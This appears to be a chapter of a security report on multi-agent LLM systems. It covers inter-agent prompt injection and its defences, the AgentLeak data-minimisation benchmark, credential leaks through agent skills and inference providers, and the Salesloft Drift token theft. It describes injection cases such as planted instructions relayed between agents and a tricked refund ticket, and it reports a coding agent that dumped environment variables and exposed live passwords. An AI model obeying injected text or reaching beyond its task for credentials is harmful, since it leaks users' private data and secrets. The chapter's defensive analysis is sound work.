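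An origin label has to follow the content through every rewording, and something other than the model should enforce it. Lee and Tiwari tried a simpler label, putting the sending agent's name in front of each message. Alone, this reduced the attacks' success rate by only 5%. Combined with special marks around the text, it stopped all their attacks, but they had written the attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones could get through. The name also identifies only the last agent to handle the text, and a model may ignore it.

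*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes a stricter system that attaches a verified source to each message, carries that source into anything derived from the message, and checks it before any protected operation. In OMNI-LEAK, the request to send the email would then have arrived with a record that part of it came from a field open to outsiders.

### Signing the messages

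Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested signed messages between agents as a defence. They list 14 kinds of attack in four categories and report how often each category succeeded:

| Category | Kinds of attack | Success with instructions to the agents as the only defence | Success with message signing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through user input | 3 | 19% | 19% |
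| Indirect, through tool results | 4 | 43% | 43% |
| Between agents, through messages | 4 | 31% | 2.8% |
| Cascading, through the orchestrator | 3 | 28% | 18% |

With signing, every message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agent that sent it, the task that produced it and the earlier contributors. The receiving agent sets unsigned messages aside. Combined with three other defences (filters on each agent's input and output, fixed tool permissions and a monitor for unusual message traffic), signing reduced the success rate of inter-agent attacks to 1.2%. Paul and Nandy report a 4.2% success rate for all attacks with all four defences in place, although their results for individual categories average about 3.2%.

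The test was small, using one six-agent system for analysing financial documents and 50 prepared injections for each kind of attack. Paul and Nandy ran each attack on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest of the three rates, so 31% is closer to a worst case than an average. They also did not adapt the injections to the new defences, and they acknowledge that attackers who adapt may do better.

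A more basic reason to doubt the 2.8% is that a signature shows only which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. In OMNI-LEAK, the SQL agent itself sent the orchestrator the planted instruction, and it would have signed that message correctly. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* also notes that an authenticated message may still contain malicious instructions. Paul and Nandy attribute the improvement to attackers' inability to forge signatures. That would explain an improvement against forged messages, but not against genuine messages from an agent that has followed an injection. The record of earlier contributors could help with genuine messages, but only if the receiving system restricts what it does with text from outside, and Paul and Nandy do not measure that separately.

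### When splitting the work contains an injection

Dividing a task among narrow agents plausibly makes it safer. Naik and colleagues themselves note that a specialist without information about the other agents can do little to affect the wider system. Lee and Tiwari's plain injections often stopped spreading after two agents when the agents did not share a full history. In a very small test with robots, *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) found that a planner that never received the injected text kept issuing legitimate subtasks, which partly kept the task on track.

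Limits on an agent have to be enforced through permissions, not just written into its instructions. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes tests on a demonstration app built with Amazon's Bedrock service. One agent had written instructions to use its ticket tool only for solar panel problems it could not resolve automatically. Posing as an ordinary user, Unit 42 got the agent to file a fraudulent ticket for a refund anyway. Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock itself. Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks was off during the tests, and it stopped all the attacks once it was turned on.

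Enforcing tool permissions outside the model also has limits. When Paul and Nandy did this for each agent, they stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool, and cascading attacks fell from 28% to 16%, but injection between agents stayed at 31%. An agent that follows an injected message can still misuse the tools it is allowed to use, and in OMNI-LEAK those tools were enough to leak data.

Whether splitting contains an injection therefore depends on what the agent that reads outside text can pass on, and on what the agents receiving it may do:

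| Agent that reads outside text | What an injection can achieve |
|---|---|
| has no private data and answers only the user | a false or misleading answer |
| can return only a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list | a wrong value, but no new instruction |
| sends free text to an orchestrator that can use private data and send mail, with a person approving each email | an attempted theft that the person has to notice |
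| sends free text to the same orchestrator, with no approval | theft of anything the user is allowed to read |

The controls in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) include using fixed formats for the output that agents pass to each other and assuming that any capable agent could be compromised. A fixed format helps only if it leaves no room for instructions, and a free-text field such as "summary" can carry an injection just as well as an email can. Many jobs need such a field, because an agent that reads complaints is not much use if it can report only a date and a category.

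When agents have to pass free text to each other, an organisation can still restrict what the receiving agents can do. If the notification agent in OMNI-LEAK had been able to email only company addresses, the numbers would not have reached the attacker by email. But an injection could still have made an agent copy them into a record the attacker could open, as happened in ServiceNow, so the organisation also has to limit where agents can write inside the company.

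## AgentLeak: sensitive data in messages between agents

The attacks on multi-agent systems described so far relied on a planted instruction, but agents can also spread sensitive data when nobody interferes, by sending each other more than the task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives an example from an audit of a healthcare workflow. A scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that would have passed any check of its output, but it had also sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent.

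Three researchers at Polytechnique Montréal published AgentLeak in February 2026 to measure how often sensitive data leaks in messages between agents. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work.

### Three fields out of 29

AgentLeak applies *data minimisation*, the principle that whoever handles personal data should collect, use and share only what the task requires. Each scenario has a private vault V, which holds all the sensitive fields, and an allowed set A, which holds the few that the task needs. The median vault has 29 fields and the median allowed set has three. A leak occurs when there is a field v in V but not in A, and a channel C, for which

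sim(v, content of C) > τ

Here sim measures how closely something in the channel matches the field in meaning, and τ is a threshold, which AgentLeak sets at 0.72.

For the scheduling agent, V includes the patient's name, preferred time, diagnoses and Social Security number, while A contains only the name and the time. The confirmation contains only data in A, so the final output does not leak. The message to the verification agent contains the diagnoses, which are in V but not in A, so it is a leak. Replacing a diagnostic code with "is being treated for diabetes" would also count as a leak if the score was above 0.72. The benchmark records only whether a channel leaked, so leaking one diagnosis counts as much as leaking the whole record.

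The researchers list seven channels and tested three of them at scale:

| Channel | Example for the scheduling task | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | the confirmation | all scenarios |
| Messages between agents | the request to the verification agent | all scenarios |
| Shared memory | notes that both agents can read | all scenarios |
| Tool inputs | a query to an insurer's system | 100 scenarios per model |
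| Logs | a record of the agent's reasoning | 100 scenarios per model |
| Tool outputs | the insurer's reply | a demonstration app |
| Files the system creates | a saved appointment letter | a demonstration app |

In the smaller tests, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, and such data generally appeared in the logs even more often.

### What a check of the final output misses

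The researchers ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. After discarding 21 failed runs, they had 4,979 traces, each covering both setups.

The final output leaked sensitive data in 43.2% of traces with one agent and 27.2% with two. But with two agents, the messages between them leaked data in 68.8% of traces and the shared memory in 46.7%. In total, 68.9% of traces had a leak in at least one of these three channels. Memory leaked only in traces where a message or the output also did.

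| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Output clean, but an internal leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

The last column matters most to an organisation that checks only what its agents tell users. Such a check misses about 60% of the traces that contain a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that it misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all traces, including those with no leak. Hidden leaks were most common in healthcare, at 62.4% of traces, and least common in corporate work, at 24.6%.

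Half of the scenarios included an attack, but the attacks barely changed how often agents leaked sensitive data in their messages. This happened in 69.3% of traces without an attack, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one, so the benchmark mostly measures ordinary oversharing by agents.

Part of the cause may be that models are less careful when their prompt describes the reader as software. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a later paper by the same team, tested this with requests that were often adversarial. Across four models, the leak rate rose from 83% when the prompt named a human user as the reader to 95% when it named an agent. The difference almost disappeared when the models had to answer in a structured data format. GPT-4o also disclosed more to a human engineer than to an ordinary user, so a technical setting may matter as much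 as a non-human reader. A controlled follow-up did not confirm the effect on Llama.

AgentLeak's comparison between one agent and two is not entirely fair. A single agent has no messages or shared memory to inspect, so AgentLeak checks only its final output, even if the agent has read the whole vault. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) also examined the earlier steps of single agents, including ones built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Across 62 scenarios, the final output leaked data in 24% to 40% of runs, but 82% to 94% of runs had a violation at some earlier step. Often a tool had returned more than the agent needed, such as a fertility appointment along with the work meetings it was looking for. A second agent creates new places for excess data to go, but a single agent may already have a lot of it.

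### How far to trust the count

AgentLeak detects leaks in three stages. The first searches for unique marker strings that the researchers put in the vaults. The second looks for recognisable formats, such as card numbers and Social Security numbers. In the third, a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, judges whether a passage discloses a vault field in different words. The third stage found 82% of the leaks, so the results depend heavily on the model's judgments.

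The judge seems reasonably accurate. On 1,000 test passages it missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages, and a human expert agreed with 94 of 100 detected leaks. The researchers call their leak rates lower bounds because the judge misses some leaks, but false alarms can inflate the rates. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) reused the scenarios with a different judge and checked it against human labels. That judge missed 19% of leaks at AgentLeak's threshold of 0.72 and 6% at 0.50, with equally few false alarms at both. The sample had only 32 leaks, but it gives no sign that AgentLeak's threshold inflated its leak count.

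The allowed set probably matters more. Two experts rated every field, and a field entered the set only if both considered it at least probably required. This left about 26 forbidden fields in a typical scenario, and a trace counts as a leak if any one of them appears in the messages. If each field had an independent 4.4% chance of appearing, about 69% of traces would leak. Real disclosures surely come in clusters, as when an agent forwards a whole record, but the traces do not record which fields leaked, so the headline rate does not distinguish a forwarded record from a single leaked field.

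The paper is also unclear about which data agents may share internally. Its main text allows some fields in messages between agents, such as the patient's name for a scheduler, but its table of definitions treats all vault data as unauthorised for internal sharing. Under the second rule, even a message containing only what the scheduler needs would count as a leak, and the 68.8% for internal messages would not be comparable with the 27.2% for final outputs.

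Leak rates also varied between tests, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figure. In separate tests of four frameworks without attacks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked through messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks in the main test, but that test's attack-free traces leaked just as often as the rest, so the choice of scenarios or the set-up must explain it. In their defence tests, final outputs leaked more often than internal channels (48% compared with 31%), the reverse of the main result. The finding that data can leak internally even when the final output is clean is much better supported than any particular rate.

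### Leak or exposure?

AgentLeak measures violations of a data minimisation policy, such as a hospital's scheduling agent sending a diagnosis to the hospital's verification agent, which does not need it. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish these violations from an increased risk of a breach and from an actual breach, in which an unauthorised party gets the data. They do not claim that every case is a breach. In ordinary language, most of their "leaks" would be called exposures, because the data has reached a place where it did not need to be.

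Exposing sensitive data to another agent still increases the risk of a leak. An injection can make an agent leak only data that the agent can reach, so a verification agent that never received the diagnoses has none in its prompt to leak. Messages may also end up in logs that more people can read than the original record.

The law does not exempt internal sharing either. US health privacy rules limit the use of medical data to the minimum necessary, and the US health department's guidance, *Minimum Necessary Requirement* (HHS), says that an organisation's policies must identify which of its own people need access. But a provider may disclose a complete record for a permitted purpose such as treatment, according to the department's questions and answers on the *minimum necessary* standard (HHS). El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that how such rules apply to messages between agents is an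 open question.

A message that contains more data than necessary does little harm if both agents serve the same employee, with the same permissions, and the system keeps no copy. If the receiving agent serves a colleague or belongs to a supplier, the message may expose the data to someone with no right to it.

### Tests on newer models

The models in AgentLeak date from 2024, but Ogundoyin and Ikram reran 485 of its scenarios, those with real coordination between agents, on newer models in systems of four to ten agents. They tracked one forbidden field per scenario, compared with about 26 in AgentLeak, and counted how often it reached an agent that the larger system had added. With GPT-5 mini this happened in 57% to 66% of scenarios, depending on how the agents were connected, and with Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9% to 12%. Gemini rarely forwarded identifiers such as account numbers, but it forwarded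 internal notes in 36% of cases and criminal histories in 64%.

The software connecting the agents mattered even more. When the same model ran in eight frameworks, the leak rate ranged from 0.3% in Google's ADK to 43% in AutoGen. This counts against AgentLeak's conclusion that the weakness is much the same everywhere, which was based on four frameworks with similar rates.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested the strongest models of 2026 on 265 new tasks in which several colleagues share one system. Every task could be solved without inappropriate information, and the prompts told the agents to prioritise privacy. With one agent per person and a coordinator, Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed 12.5% of the facts that did not belong in the task, GPT-6 Astra 16% and Claude Fable 5.1 18%, counting a fact if it appeared in any of three runs. These are shares of facts, so the share of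 runs with at least one leak would be higher. In at least 80% of each model's runs, the agents either disclosed something they shouldn't have or failed to collect a fact the task needed.

The mistakes had become subtler, though. In a single-agent test, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never disclosed personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%). But it disclosed 36% of the private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the medical appointment that explained why somebody was unavailable at ten, and 43% of the facts that only looked relevant.

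Shared memory added nothing to AgentLeak's total, but it was a serious problem once several people used the system. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol's agents both private and shared memory reduced leaks in their messages, partly because the agents sent fewer messages. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong colleague rose from 15–28% to 36–50%.

### Filtering what agents send each other

Most of the defences El Yagoubi and colleagues tried protected only the final output. Filtering that output reduced its leak rate from 48% to 1% but left the rate for internal messages between agents at 31%, because the filter did not check those messages. Telling the agents to respect privacy reduced output leaks to 19% but internal leaks only to 29%.

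The researchers then built an interceptor that masked forbidden fields in messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The drop in completion was modest, but the interceptor had the benchmark's own list of the data allowed in each channel. In 50 other scenarios, banning agents from sharing any sensitive data with each other reduced completion to between 35% and 65%.

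Filtering can work better when it depends on who will receive the data. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, hides a value only from agents without permission to see it. It left 29% of unauthorised disclosures in place and preserved 94% of legitimate ones. Masking everything left 28% of unauthorised disclosures in place but preserved 21% of legitimate ones. Nearly all of RECONS's remaining failures involved values that the detector had not recognised.

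Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026), in *Judging Before Propagation*, also consider where the data will go next. A scheduling service may be entitled to an appointment's details when the next agent, which sends notifications, is not. One version of their method withholds the details from both, and the other gives them to the scheduler but removes them before the next handoff. In 144 test cases, the method reduced unauthorised disclosures by 86% to 94% compared with a baseline that judges each handoff separately, and kept at least 93.6% of that baseline's accuracy on the tasks. The method requires a handoff plan that stays fixed during the task.

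Filters like these inspect what each message discloses, but a recipient might also piece a secret together from several harmless messages. For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls controls on individual messages a partial solution. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran about 179,000 checks for such reconstruction and confirmed no cases, so direct disclosure seems the more urgent problem, at least in these scenarios.

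All of these methods need someone to decide what data each recipient may receive. In a benchmark, experts do this in advance, but in practice an employee types a request in ordinary language, and *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists working out what data such a request requires as an unsolved problem. Gupta and colleagues substantially reduced violations by marking private facts and supplying cleaned versions of the needed ones, but they point out that this assumes someone has already made the judgement the model is supposed to make. A hospital can write down what a scheduler needs because it schedules appointments every day, but it will find this harder for an assistant that takes any request.

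## Credentials exposed by agent skills, coding agents and model providers

Deciding which agents should see a password or an API key is easier than deciding which should see a patient's diagnosis, because the service that checks a credential needs it and the language model almost never does. Credentials still get into models' prompts, often because a developer printed a key while debugging and forgot to remove the line.

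### How a key gets into the prompt

An agent running on an employee's computer can usually read whatever the employee can. It may open a configuration file that contains a database password, or run a program whose output includes a token. It may also list the machine's environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to each program and that developers often use for API keys. In each case, the software around the model adds the text to the prompt, as it does with every tool result.

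When an agent instead of a person runs a program that prints a key, the model receives the key and can repeat it in an answer, a tool call or a message to another agent. The key may also end up in logs. Because the agent's software normally resends the whole prompt at every step, a key printed at step 3 of a 50-step task goes to the model's provider in each of the 47 remaining requests.

Credentials can leak without an attacker, but the leaks give attackers more places to look. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who got into one of the company's servers through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that ran its models. The intruder could have watched users' requests as the server processed them. Logs had also exposed two customers' API keys, which NEAR AI revoked.

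### What 17,022 skills did with credentials

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as collecting data from websites. The instructions are in a plain-language text file. The agent's software adds this text to the prompt, and the model follows it and runs the scripts. In many products the scripts run directly on the user's machine, with access to its environment variables, configuration files and network, although nobody has granted the skill any particular credential. The skill's author is often a stranger who published it on a public marketplace.

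In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agent skills leak credentials. They recorded all 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP as of 12 February 2026 and drew a random sample of 10%. They counted a leak whenever a credential reached a recipient or channel that the skill neither declared nor needed for its stated purpose.

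The researchers narrowed the 17,022 skills to 3,156 candidates with a keyword search, then an analysis of the text and of where the code sent its data. They ran each candidate with Anthropic's Claude Code in an isolated container holding mock credentials that carried a marker unique to that skill. Each skill ran three times on its advertised task and three times with an injection planted in the content it read. The researchers flagged the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the attacked runs. Three reviewers then compared each flagged skill's behaviour with its description and cleared 907 that sent credentials only where their descriptions said they would.

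That left 520 leaking skills, or 3.1% of the sample. If the sample is representative, the whole marketplace had about 5,200. The reviewers attributed 437 of the 520 to carelessness and 83 to malice. The careless skills contained 1,371 separate issues:

| What the developer did | Example | Issues | Share | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed a credential in the program's output | a forgotten debugging line | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
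| Wrote a credential into the skill itself | an API key in the source code | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
| Passed a credential insecurely | a password in a command's arguments, which other programs can read | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Left a credential in a stray file | a private key in a temporary folder | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

Some skills appear in more than one row. If we include the 337 issues in malicious skills, printing still accounts for 59% of the total. One skill for Google Workspace printed the user's OAuth tokens, including the refresh token, which lets software obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. The researchers confirmed in the sandbox that an injection could then extract the tokens.

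Most of the malicious skills were designed to do more than steal a single key. Just over half of their issues involved giving an attacker remote control of the machine, and another third involved disguising the code. One simpler skill advertised weather forecasts but read the user's credential file and sent it to an outside server.

Chen and colleagues write that 397 of the leaking skills (76.3%) can be detected only by analysing the instructions and the code together, but their data don't support this well. Their first filter analysed the two separately, and only 111 candidates triggered both analyses, so at least 286 of the 397 must have triggered just one. A reviewer may well need both the instructions and the code to decide whether a leak is real, but a simple scanner can find most of the candidates.

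They also report that 72% of the skills with hardcoded credentials showed signs of AI-assisted development, and suggest that coding assistants spread the practice. They give no comparable figure for skills without hardcoded credentials, so the 72% may only reflect how common AI-assisted development is among all skills.

### Did the exposed keys still work?

Of the 520 skills that leaked credentials, 466 (89.6%) exposed one while running, in tests that used mock credentials. The paper describes 89.6% of the leaked credentials as "immediately exploitable", but the figure is a share of skills, not of credentials. Chen and colleagues report no test of the real keys they found in source code, which would have meant logging in to strangers' accounts, so the number that still worked is unknown.

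The claim that all 466 leaked during normal use is also hard to reconcile with the classification. In 237 of the 520 skills, the leak appeared under attack but in at most one of the three ordinary runs. The other 283, about 54%, leaked in at least two ordinary runs, which is still a large number of skills exposing credentials without an attack.

Chen and colleagues reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, which acknowledged the findings and began removing skills within 48 hours. All 83 malicious skills have been removed. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which they had written a credential into the skill, although another passage of the paper describes all 107 affected repositories as fixed.

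Skills spread through *forks*, independent copies of a code repository that other developers make and change. Deleting credentials from the original does not delete them from its forks, and the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks. Malicious code spread in a similar way, with one payload appearing in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

### Two million decoy secrets

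A key in a prompt also reaches the inference provider, the company that runs the model, and often other companies on the way. Many applications send their requests to a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards them to one of many inference providers. The connections are encrypted, but each company along the route can read the whole prompt. Customers generally cannot see what these companies do with it.

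From July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, and his team sent about two million prompts containing decoy secrets to widely used AI services and watched for anyone using the secrets. The decoys included web addresses, passwords and working keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. No legitimate system had any reason to use them. Moore reported the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

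*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researcher put each fake secret in only one prompt and sent that prompt once, to one provider. If a stranger later uses a secret, the researcher can trace it to that prompt, and so to the provider, model, time and privacy setting. If the same secret had gone to five providers, any of them could have leaked it.

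This works best when the prompt goes straight to the provider. When a router and a reseller handle it first, the key identifies the route, but any company on that route could have leaked it. Moore's team therefore also traced the routes, partly by including image addresses that revealed which systems opened them. Of the roughly 2,000 routes the team mapped, several hundred passed through at least one unknown system, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. For those routes, Faisal therefore overstates the case in saying that any use of a secret would show exactly which link had leaked it.

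### Who used the decoys

Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers had broken into at least three providers, the first by mid-July, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attackers tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

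In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were flagged for Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider should not routinely store a prompt after processing it. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." Some of the keys stolen in the largest breach came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. This is unconfirmed, but if it is correct, no rule about later storage could have protected them.

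Credentials also leaked without a break-in when sellers on one marketplace for model access offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and kept customers' prompts. KBY Technologies describes one person on a home connection in France who took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. Dragos also found a router that forwarded some of its traffic to this marketplace without disclosing it. The operator told Dragos that it had stopped.

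Dragos found that systems at a Chinese AI lab, which it does not name, opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the prompts it sent to the lab's models between July and October. For requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention, the share was about two-thirds. One address appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters, so somebody must have kept the rest. A log of web addresses would be enough to explain this, although KBY Technologies takes it as proof that the full prompt was stored.

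MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, described a log of that kind in a notice on 24 November, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The company said its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some requests, including Zero Data Retention requests, stored them and automatically opened some. MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. Apart from the opened addresses, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

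### What the experiment can and cannot establish

A used decoy is strong evidence of a leak, because the secret existed in only one prompt. A thief may copy prompts without trying the keys in them, and a provider may store prompts for years without opening the links, so an unused decoy is only weak evidence that a prompt was not copied or stored. The experiment can therefore show that a provider leaked prompts but cannot rule out a leak, and the three breaches are a minimum. Two million is the number of prompts sent, not the number stolen.

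Dragos has not named the three providers, which makes its findings harder to check, but other companies have confirmed parts of its account. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, which are providers' entry points for particular models. OpenRouter withdrew the status from some of them only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has said whether the three removed providers are the three that Dragos found breached.

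Together AI told customers in *Security event* that an incident had involved some of the prompts they sent in June and July. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's AI coding agents had published a credential in a public code repository. The credential gave access to a private store of customers' prompts that Together AI had kept for software testing. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, an outsider downloaded the prompts, which included five of the researchers' decoy credentials, and then tested secrets found in them.

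### A coding agent's confession

Udinmwen (2026) reported a related case that November in the TechRadar article *'I leaked secrets'*. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. It also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. The exposed credentials included production passwords and tokens for a personnel system.

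The finding comes from the security vendor NordLayer, and the evidence Udinmwen puts first is the agent's own account of what it did. That is weak evidence, because a model can write a plausible account whether or not it is accurate. A record of the files the agent opened and the requests it sent would be much better, and would also help establish who received the passwords. The behaviour is still believable, because reading a whole file is an easy way to find one setting, and Chen and colleagues' tests show how readily credentials get from a program's output into a prompt.

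Udinmwen also points out that such agents have no institutional memory and ignore past warnings. An agent that starts each session afresh will reopen a file that contains passwords, whereas an employee who had learned what was in it would probably be more careful. The lasting fix is to change what the file contains or what the agent can open.

### Keeping keys out, and revoking those that got in

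Programmers often move a key from the source code to an environment variable to avoid publishing it by accident. This helps, but it does little to keep the key from an agent, because a skill's scripts can read the same variables. It is safer to keep credentials out of everything the agent can read and have separate software add them to a request after the model has written it.

Scanning can catch some of the rest. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, argues for stopping secrets on the employee's laptop, before any model receives them. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, but Chen and colleagues, who have no product to sell, recommend something similar. They want developers to scan every skill before publishing it, and the agent's software to remove recognisable credentials from a program's output before that output enters the prompt. The second measure looks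 especially useful to me against skills that print credentials, because one change to the agent's software would protect users from many careless skills.

Scanners can easily miss ordinary passwords, which have no fixed format to search for. False alarms are also common. About five in six of the skills that Chen and colleagues' first filter selected were not confirmed to leak credentials, so someone has to check the results.

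Once a credential has reached a prompt, a log or a public repository, its owner should revoke it so that the service stops accepting it. If the owner only deletes it from the file, any copy in a fork, in a provider's logs or held by a thief still works, as the theft of tokens from Salesloft's Drift chat agent also showed. Speed matters, but late revocation is still worthwhile. Faisal writes that one AWS key Moore's team planted on 21 October was first used the next day and was still in use three weeks later.

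Owners should not wait for proof of theft either. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advises anyone who used three of them on its platform to treat every secret in their prompts to those models as exposed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. Customers have to search their prompts and the models' answers for keys, passwords and private links, and revoke what they find. They can do this only if they saved the prompts, and keys can also leak from those saved prompts.

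Dragos recommends choosing providers directly and avoiding resellers, which reduces the number of companies that can read a prompt. It also advises developers to plant their own decoy credentials and treat any use of one as an incident. If a thief tries a decoy placed beside real keys, the owner then knows to revoke the real ones.

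## Salesloft Drift: tokens stolen from an AI chat agent

In August 2025 an intruder used stolen OAuth tokens held by Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Salesloft, which makes Drift, kept these tokens so that the agent could work in other services its customers used, mainly Salesforce, where companies store customer records and support tickets. The intruder copied records from many customers' Salesforce accounts and searched them for passwords and keys.

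The usual figure for the size of the breach, "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", comes from Austin Larsen of Google's Threat Intelligence Group, quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Later accounts tend to drop "potentially". Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), for example, states that attackers compromised the business applications of more than 700 entities. Salesforce said at the time that the breach had affected a "small number of customers". The 700 is best read as the number of organisations that may have lost data.

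### From a code repository to customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate. Most of the dates below come from the notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, and the rest from Google and CyberScoop.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins |
| March to June | The intruder uses Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, to download from several repositories, add a guest user and set up automated workflows |
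| Not published | The intruder enters Drift's Amazon cloud environment and takes customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8–18 August | The intruder uses the tokens to copy data from Salesforce |
| 19 August | Salesloft first warns customers |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active tokens, which ends the intruder's access to Salesforce |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
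| 16 September | Drift returns |

Mandiant found that the intruder used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, and took code and secrets stored in environment variables. Those secrets may well have given the intruder access to the cloud environment, but Salesloft does not say so in its notices. It also does not explain there how the intruder got into the GitHub account, an omission CyberScoop pointed out in September.

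Salesloft initially understated the scope of the breach, saying that it affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, added that the intruder had also used Drift Email tokens to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Elastic (2025), a software company that used Drift, had received no notification but investigated anyway. It found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that Drift Email had exposed one mailbox.

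The intruder's identity is also unclear. Google calls the intruder UNC6395 and had not determined its origins at the time of publication. Cloudflare calls it GRUB1. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the theft to ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group, as part of a year-long campaign. That attribution may merge separate operations. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) treats the Drift intruder as distinct from a second group, UNC6040, and the extortion emails in ShinyHunters' name went to UNC6040's victims.

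We also don't know what happened to the stolen credentials. In late August 2025, Mandiant had not seen anyone use them in the cases it was investigating, but the theft had occurred only days earlier.

### Why nobody had to deceive a model

The Drift breach was not prompt injection, and the chat agent was not used in the theft. In the published accounts, the intruder planted no text for Drift's model to read and got no data out through its answers.

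The stolen tokens were enough to get the data because companies that connected Drift to Salesforce had given it standing permission to query their records, with nobody approving each query. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so Salesforce answered the intruder's queries as it would have answered Drift's. Extra login checks don't prevent this, because the token is used in place of a login. The FBI makes a similar observation about UNC6040's campaign, in which victims approved a malicious app. It notes that Salesforce issues the tokens, so the app's activity can look like that of a trusted integration.

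A model that resisted every injection would therefore have made no difference here, nor would a chat filter or a check on outgoing links like the one that failed in EchoLeak. The intruder stole Drift's tokens and used them directly, rather than tricking the program into misusing its authority as the user did with Hardy's compiler.

Excessive permissions make both token theft and prompt injection worse. A website chatbot may need to look up a visitor or record a sales lead, but it probably doesn't need to export all of a company's support tickets.

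The intruder's queries came from different network addresses than Drift's. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses. The intruder used rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and one of the intruder's programs connected to Salesforce under the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher".

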